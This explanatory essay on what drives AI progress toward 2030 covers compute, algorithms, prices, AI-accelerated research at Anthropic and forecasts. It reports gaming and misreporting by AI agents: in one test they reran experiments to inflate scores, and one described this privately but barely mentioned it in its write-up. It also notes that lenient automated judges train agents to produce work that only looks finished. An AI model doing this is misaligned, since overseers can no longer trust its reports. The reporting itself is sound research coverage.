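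The July equation predicts that a frontier model released in December 2026 will succeed on about 81% of 90-minute tasks. Workers could test this prediction by rating answers from current models under the same rules as before.

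## What drives the gains, and what forecasters expect

The gains that researchers have extrapolated to 2030 have several causes. Developers have trained models with more computing power and on more kinds of tasks, found better algorithms, and let models work longer on each task. Lately they have also used AI to help with the research. Each of these sources of progress could slow, but not necessarily for the same reason or at the same time.

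### Computing power and the money to pay for it

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it grows almost 70-fold in three years. Better chips offset part of the cost, but developers still need much more money each year.

Their revenue has also grown quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined growth of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026 so far. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's did. If the two started a year with equal revenue, their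 total would grow about 6.8-fold that year and 8.3-fold the next. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total.

Borrowing can cover some of the gap. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. It could become one later, particularly if revenue growth falters after companies have committed to new data centres.

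Chips and electricity may be harder to get than money. China already faces a chip limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030 but thinks export controls will restrict its most important ways of scaling up. Running models on office work looks less constrained than training better ones. In another essay, Epoch estimates that the data centres now under way could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

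### Algorithms that need scale

Better algorithms achieve the same performance with less computing power. An earlier estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues, from the MIT group that produced the survey of workers' ratings, removed innovations from small language models and measured how much more computing power the models needed to perform equally well. Most innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

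Most of the remaining gain seems to come from changes that matter more at larger scale. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a small test, the Transformer needed about 1/8 as much computing power as an LSTM. With the amounts of computing power typical of 2017, it needed about 1/77 as much, and extrapolating to 2023 amounts gives about 1/350. Better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from multiplied the gain by a further 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could explain.

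Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if energy, chip supply or regulation stops computing power from growing, algorithmic progress may slow substantially as well. Researchers might also struggle to find the next big improvement, because it could look unremarkable in small tests. The study does not show that algorithms are improving more slowly now. Its largest experimental model had 29 million parameters, so its figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate it cites were worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

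*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a reply. It first states the problem in an extreme form:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training. If *A* is 10 and *T* is 5, capability is 25. Doubling *T* raises capability to 100, but doubling *A* changes nothing because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. If capability worked this way, even a brilliant automated researcher would need more chips to raise it further.

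But developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to scale up. If computing power became scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that need less of it. Nobody can tell from the historical record how well they would succeed, because computing power kept growing throughout.

### Training on work that is hard to mark

Sceptics expect slower progress on memos and other work without an answer key, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt.

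*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Suppose total computing power grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. If that share rises to 50% over two years, the computing power used for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold. After that, it can hardly grow faster than the total. The slower pace would still be fast, since the paper's median forecast is only three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI).

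It's hard to say how much this would matter, because nobody has cleanly separated the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other changes made around the same time. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning in the same few months that models started producing long chains of reasoning and using more computation on each task.

To make up for the lack of answer keys, companies are buying simulated professional tasks that come with marking criteria. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, used software to generate the criteria. Each task asks an agent to replicate a scientific paper, and a judge marks the attempt against criteria for that paper. Hughes reports that the judge's marks agree with people's. Training on these tasks produced Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that uses coding agents as tools. It beat Claude Opus 4.8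 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't seen in training.

This is a good sign for work that an automated judge can compare against a detailed reference answer, such as a published paper. Marketing plans and advice often have no such reference. Automated judges can also be too lenient, as they were on the Remote Labor Index. An agent trained to score well with a lenient judge would learn to produce work that only looks finished, which is already a common fault.

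### More computation at lower prices

A model can often do better if it works longer, checks its results or makes several attempts, and the heaviest users already pay a lot for this. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year, far more than most employers would spend on an office worker's software.

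Falling prices could make such use affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the researcher's $2,400 a day would fall to about $185 after one year and $14 after two.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter when that level is new and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors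 catch up.

None of the five benchmarks consists of office work. Investors may also account for part of the decline in prices, as a reader of the essay objected, because their funding lets AI companies sell at a loss. Prices might rise if the companies had to become profitable.

Checking the work is the biggest cost in many office tasks, and cheaper models wouldn't reduce it. Running GPT-5 on a GDPval task cost about 76 cents, so making it free would have saved almost nothing. Lower prices help more with long projects, such as those in the Remote Labor Index, where Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. A 13-fold fall in prices would cut that to under $12, or allow 13 attempts for the same money.

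### AI's part in AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, progress could continue even if some of the other inputs slow. The best evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying the company, saw training data, staffing figures and results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

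The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate depends on the method, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Different analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

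METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. Researchers mostly use the models as assistants and stay in charge of the work.

In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were correct, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast. For example, if half the research work became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the work would take 54% as long overall, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

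#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material commercially sensitive and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

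Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the matter.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the evidence about the cause that is still public. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot, and the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Both facts fit METR's explanation but don't rule out others.

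The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump. He finds that the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before once he allows for that. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. His reply is hard to evaluate because the other reasons are mostly in the redacted parts.

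Anthropic's public account was less reliable. The company said in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, while its private figures came to 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold at the time.

The biggest gap in the evidence on office work is that the index measures tasks that are easy to check. If progress on written office tasks had also doubled in speed, the effect would be noticeable but not enormous. The MIT survey's equation puts a December 2026 frontier model's success rate on 90-minute tasks at 81%. For December 2027, it puts the rate at 86%, or 91% if progress were twice as fast.

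#### Agents that research alone

AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents that hadn't seen a recent paper by human researchers could rediscover the training improvement it described, a method that lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors to develop their own technique, which had to beat a strong existing one.

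Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and leaving out gains from other causes. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would raise their scores. Fable 5 described some reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. A human would therefore have to check everything these agents reported.

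Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still didn't match its results. This suggests that models struggle to carry out ideas as well as to have them. The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by sceptical computer scientists, also accepts that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but warns that such tasks are a narrow part of research.

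These findings are compatible with METR's. A researcher at Anthropic can drop a bad idea or notice a suspicious result, while Epoch's agents had nobody to do that. An accountant or lawyer may find the same difference between using a model as an assistant and giving it a month's work to do unsupervised.

The size of the speed-up depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a 10% improvement in AI sped up research enough to produce another 2%, which produced another 0.4%, and so on, the total would level off at 12.5%. For the process to continue indefinitely, each improvement would have to produce another at least as large, which in this example would require a loop five times as strong.

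METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the study. Developers could still choose to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to do so, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, The Indian Express reports. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. METR's data on Anthropic, which run to October, show no slowdown.

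### What experts and the public expect

The expert panel with the most specific forecast about everyday work predicted how much people would use AI, not how good it would be. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. One question was what percentage of American work hours a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study, or a similar one, would estimate as assisted by generative AI. The median answers were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*.

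Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, made forecasts for 2027 close to the experts' but were very unsure. They gave a 52% chance that the share would be below 10% and about a 27% chance that it would be above 15%.

An answer of 18% could reflect employers' slow adoption of models or workers' reluctance to use them, as well as limits on what the models can do. The measure could even miss the most complete automation, because a task that an agent does alone leaves no working hours to report as assisted.

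A survey of nearly 200 economists, AI professionals, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) instead covered the wider economy, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The respondents' forecasts of how many adults will be working depend on employers and policy as well as on what models can do.

Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* describes a paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is affiliated with Anthropic. The paper sets out three scenarios, which are not meant as forecasts. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs falls by 21.5%. In the middle scenario, employment in those jobs falls by 3.9%. The paper also includes an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults. Using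 the median answers in the paper's model gives results close to the middle scenario.

### A laboratory head and a sceptic

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on a call in October 2026 that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. According to The Random Archivist's *2027*, he expected further acceleration over the next 12 months because of recursive self-improvement. Pichai can see evidence that outsiders can't, but he also has an interest in telling shareholders that Google's spending on AI is paying off.

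Amodei has made a more direct forecast about office jobs, warning of a white-collar "bloodbath". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this warning with the finding by Anthropic's own economist that AI has had no significant effect on the American labour market so far. The finding is about the present, so it can't refute a forecast about the coming years. Such warnings may be sincere, but they also advertise how powerful Anthropic's products are.

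Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early predictions about solar power and batteries, expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology but sees no sign of a sudden explosion. He has a reputation as a forecaster to protect, and he concedes that others have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. By contrast, 80,000 Hours reports that Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. If they did, a forecast that AI will assist with 18% of work hours in 2030 would be irrelevant.

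### How earlier forecasts have fared

In a 2023 survey, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They also thought AI might be able to download an open language model and train it further on its own as soon as 2028, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. AI has more or less reached that milestone early. In Epoch's 2026 test, agents planned and ran such training themselves, although they worked offline and their techniques weren't very good. 2047 is still far off, and one early milestone doesn't show that the forecast is too late.

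Forecasters have also been too optimistic about whole projects. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* market bet on the highest official score by the end of 2026. Before Claude Fable 5's result appeared, they put about even odds on a score above 30% and roughly a three-in-four chance on one above 20%. With less than four weeks left, the best published score is 15.8%. But that score dates from July, and the leaderboard has no result for any newer model, so the traders may have overestimated how often people would run the test as well as how quickly models would improve.
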